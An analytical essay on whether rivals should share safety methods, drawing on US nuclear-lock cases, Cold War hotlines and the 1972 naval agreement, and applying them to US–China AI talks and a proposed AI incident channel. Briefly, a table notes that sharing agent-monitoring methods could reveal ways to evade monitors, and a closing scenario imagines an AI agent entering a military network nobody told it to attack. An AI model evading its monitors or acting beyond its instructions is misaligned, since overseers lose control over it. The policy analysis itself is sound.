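One objection is that help with safety rewards countries for building nuclear weapons. The effect is probably small, since no government would spend billions on a bomb just to get help securing it. But the help might look like acceptance of the new arsenal and weaken pressure on the next country not to build one.

Safer weapons may also encourage riskier deployment. A state that distrusts its own safeguards may store warheads apart from its missiles, as Pakistan reportedly did for years. With good locks, it might keep the weapons assembled and send them to units near the border. Suppose a state has 10 assembled weapons, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year. The total risk is about 0.1 per cent a year. If locks make each weapon ten times safer but the state then assembles 150, the total risk rises to about 0.15 per cent.

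Sharing safety methods can also reveal secrets. Explaining a lock inside a warhead may mean explaining how the warhead works, and a rival who understands the lock may find a way to defeat it. The recipient also has reason to be suspicious, because a foreign device could contain a hidden switch that disables the recipient's weapons.

### When the United States shared and when it refused

Jeffrey Ding, whose work on general-purpose technologies stresses skills over inventions, compared four decisions about nuclear safety in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

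| Country | Period | Methods at issue | Working ties between weapons scientists | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Almost none | Share |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | New and limited | Withhold |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Almost none | Withhold |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Share |

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke about the new American locks on nuclear weapons at a conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Once Soviet engineers knew what such a lock had to do, they could design their own without American drawings or laboratory visits. It is unclear how much the speech influenced them.

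Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and security that was eager to learn. From 1994, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. But the Clinton administration would not share permissive action links. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that officials feared teaching China too much about American weapons. The laboratory exchanges ended after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs.

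After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get a Pakistani bomb. According to Sanger and Broad, the United States had spent almost $100 million by 2007 on helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and radiation detectors. It did not share the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly because officials saw legal obstacles, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan also suspected that American locks might contain a "kill switch".

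**Russia.** American and Soviet scientists began working together in 1988, when each side measured an underground explosion at the other's test site. The heads of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and in December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security. Scientists then worked together on storing and monitoring warheads and fissile material. They agreed on security rules in advance and discussed procedures and general techniques rather than specific warhead designs.

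Ding attributes the pattern to how complex the methods are. A speech or an article can convey a basic method as a general idea. A complex method depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers have to work together to pass it on, and they will do this only if they trust one another to respect agreed limits.

### Tacit knowledge or politics?

Good political relations do not explain which countries received more help. The Soviet Union learned of the locks just after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, while China got less in the 1990s despite being a major trading partner. Ding's explanation fits this contrast well, because a public speech has few drawbacks even when the listener is an enemy.

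Russia is a harder case for his argument. By 1994 it was poor and no longer an enemy, and it had thousands of warheads that its guards might fail to protect. Washington therefore had much more to gain from helping Russia than from helping China, whose arsenal was small. The trust between American and Russian scientists was also partly a result of better political relations, since both governments had approved the 1988 experiment. Legal obstacles help explain the decision on Pakistan but not the one on China, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state.

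The reported reason for refusing China also fits Ding's theory only loosely. Officials worried about revealing secrets, which are different from tacit knowledge. Teaching another country to build a fireproof warhead container may take months without revealing much about the bomb inside. A single measurement could reveal far more, even though it can be passed on in a second.

The four cases are too few, and differ too much in need, law, secrecy and friendship, to isolate the effect of trust between engineers. Most plausibly, leaders decide whether to help, and working ties limit how much help they can give. The end of the Chinese exchanges shows how quickly politics can cut those ties.

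### Which AI safety methods could a rival receive?

For AI, a government has to ask how much teaching a safety method needs and, separately, what else the method would give away.

| Safety method | What it takes to pass it on | What else it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring a person to decide on any nuclear launch | A general idea | Almost nothing |
| Reporting serious accidents | An agreed form and definition | Faults in the reporting state's systems |
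| Removing dangerous material from training data | A general idea, though doing it well takes practice | A list of what to remove is also a guide to what is dangerous |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Published tests are enough for public models; unreleased ones need close technical work | How strong a model is, and which abilities worry its owner |
| Protecting model weights from theft | General standards pass easily; fitting them to a data centre needs close work | Weak points that a spy could use |
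| Monitoring AI agents and stopping those that disobey | Close work on a particular system | Ways to evade the monitor, and more reliable agents for any purpose |
| Training models on human preferences | Published methods, plus a lot of practice | A more capable and useful model |

The last row describes something that has already happened. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from human preferences, partly to make systems do what people want. Five years later a version of it helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Safety methods for military systems can also add capability. A method that makes a swarm of drones follow orders reliably prevents accidents, but it also makes the swarm a better weapon. A lock on a nuclear bomb, by contrast, improves safety without making the bomb more powerful.

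RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares AI safety with permissive action links and warns against accidentally advancing Chinese AI. It suggests that the United States may do better to discuss risk-management procedures and incident reports rather than cooperate on technical work, but it also says that experts who meet now will find it easier to cooperate later. These points conflict if Ding is right, because officials who discuss only procedures will not build the trust between engineers that sharing complex methods requires.

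Joint work on open-weight models would partly solve this. Researchers from both countries could study how to remove a dangerous skill from a model that anyone can already download, and neither side would have to reveal its best system. They might still discover techniques that improve stronger models, so some risk would remain. Joint work against criminals and terrorists is also easier to justify at home than joint work on each other's military systems.

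Engineers would need to share methods rather than finished software, because a rival might distrust the software as Pakistan distrusted American nuclear weapon locks. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the National Security Agency had got a weakened random-number generator, a component of encryption, into an international standard. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to refuse American safety software that their own engineers could not rebuild and test.

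The two countries have few working relationships to build on. Ten years ago they opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI reports that strategic competition has since derailed official work on the subject, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

Rivals can also warn each other without sharing technical knowledge, through confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting either side's forces.

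During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. Moscow broadcast its final acceptance over the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. The line, often pictured as a red telephone, carried typed text, which gave each side a written record and time to translate accurately.

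The hotline proved useful in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, American carriers sent aircraft towards it, and President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. Soviet forces were watching the American fleet, so they could check the message against what the aircraft did.

Warships posed a more routine danger. American and Soviet vessels followed each other closely in the 1960s, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required crews to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also established common signals and regular meetings where naval officers reviewed recent incidents, but it did not require either navy to give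 up any ships.

In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters. It worked because neither navy wanted accidental collisions, but it could not prevent deliberate ones. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to challenge the American claim to a right of passage through Soviet waters.

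Hotlines also depend on the other side's willingness to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

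In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a basic method in Ding's sense, since it could be shared in one sentence without revealing anything about either country's systems, but neither side could verify it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the next round of talks, describes the statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration.

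The next official talks came more than two years after Geneva. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). The first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

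The presidents endorsed the idea when Xi visited the White House later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ slightly:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
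| New communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the talks are not only about systems far beyond human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text kept "AI". A separate Chinese account of the meeting added that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse.

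*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) judges the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. They can still make an accidental escalation less likely. This is a lower standard than arms control, but it avoids the problem of inspections, which stops many treaties, because neither side has to open its data centres.

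### The November meeting

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release and for keeping people in command of them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader but vaguer than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. A general who approved an offensive would be "involved" even if drones then chose every target. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep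 humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

It is still unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned. The presidents discussed AI before the deadline, and the governments may count that as the exchange. But Bessent described an understanding between the two leaders, not a session where officials compared testing methods.

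EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. China's foreign ministry had said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A channel for warnings can work despite this disagreement, since the two governments can answer each other's messages without agreeing on regulation.

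### Would an incident channel work?

If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese military network that nobody had told it to attack, a quick message from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of a war. But Chinese officials might have no way to tell what instructions the agent had received, whereas in 1967 Soviet forces could watch where the American aircraft went. A government could also use such a message to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

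The value of a warning depends heavily on the sender's honesty. Suppose that one in ten intrusions by a rival's AI agents is accidental and that the rival reports every accident. If it also calls one in three of its deliberate attacks an accident, only 25 per cent of its reports are true. That share rises to about 85 per cent if it lies about only one attack in 50. A report would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything and gave enough detail to find and remove the agent. But those details might reveal secrets about how the agent works.

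The governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's hold on power as well as to international security. Beijing might treat an American chatbot that spread banned political material in China as a security incident, while Washington might see it as ordinary free speech. Both sides would more easily accept an escaped AI agent, a stolen model or a false alarm in a missile-warning system as a reason to call.

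Agreeing on test methods may be simpler. Perry World House points out that private firms develop much of the technology, so some of their standards and testing practices are already public. Negotiators can refer to these public standards and tests without describing a classified programme. Governments could, for example, agree on which published tests an AI system must pass before it handles missile warnings, though each would still have to trust the other to run them.

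It also matters who runs the channel. The naval agreement brought together officers who understood ships and had a professional interest in avoiding collisions. The AI dialogue began inside trade talks, and its main American spokesman has been Treasury Secretary Bessent. That gives it the attention of senior officials, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and trade officials may not know what to do when an AI agent appears in a military network. Regular exercises between the technical and military staff who would handle such an incident would do more for the channel than another statement by the presidents.
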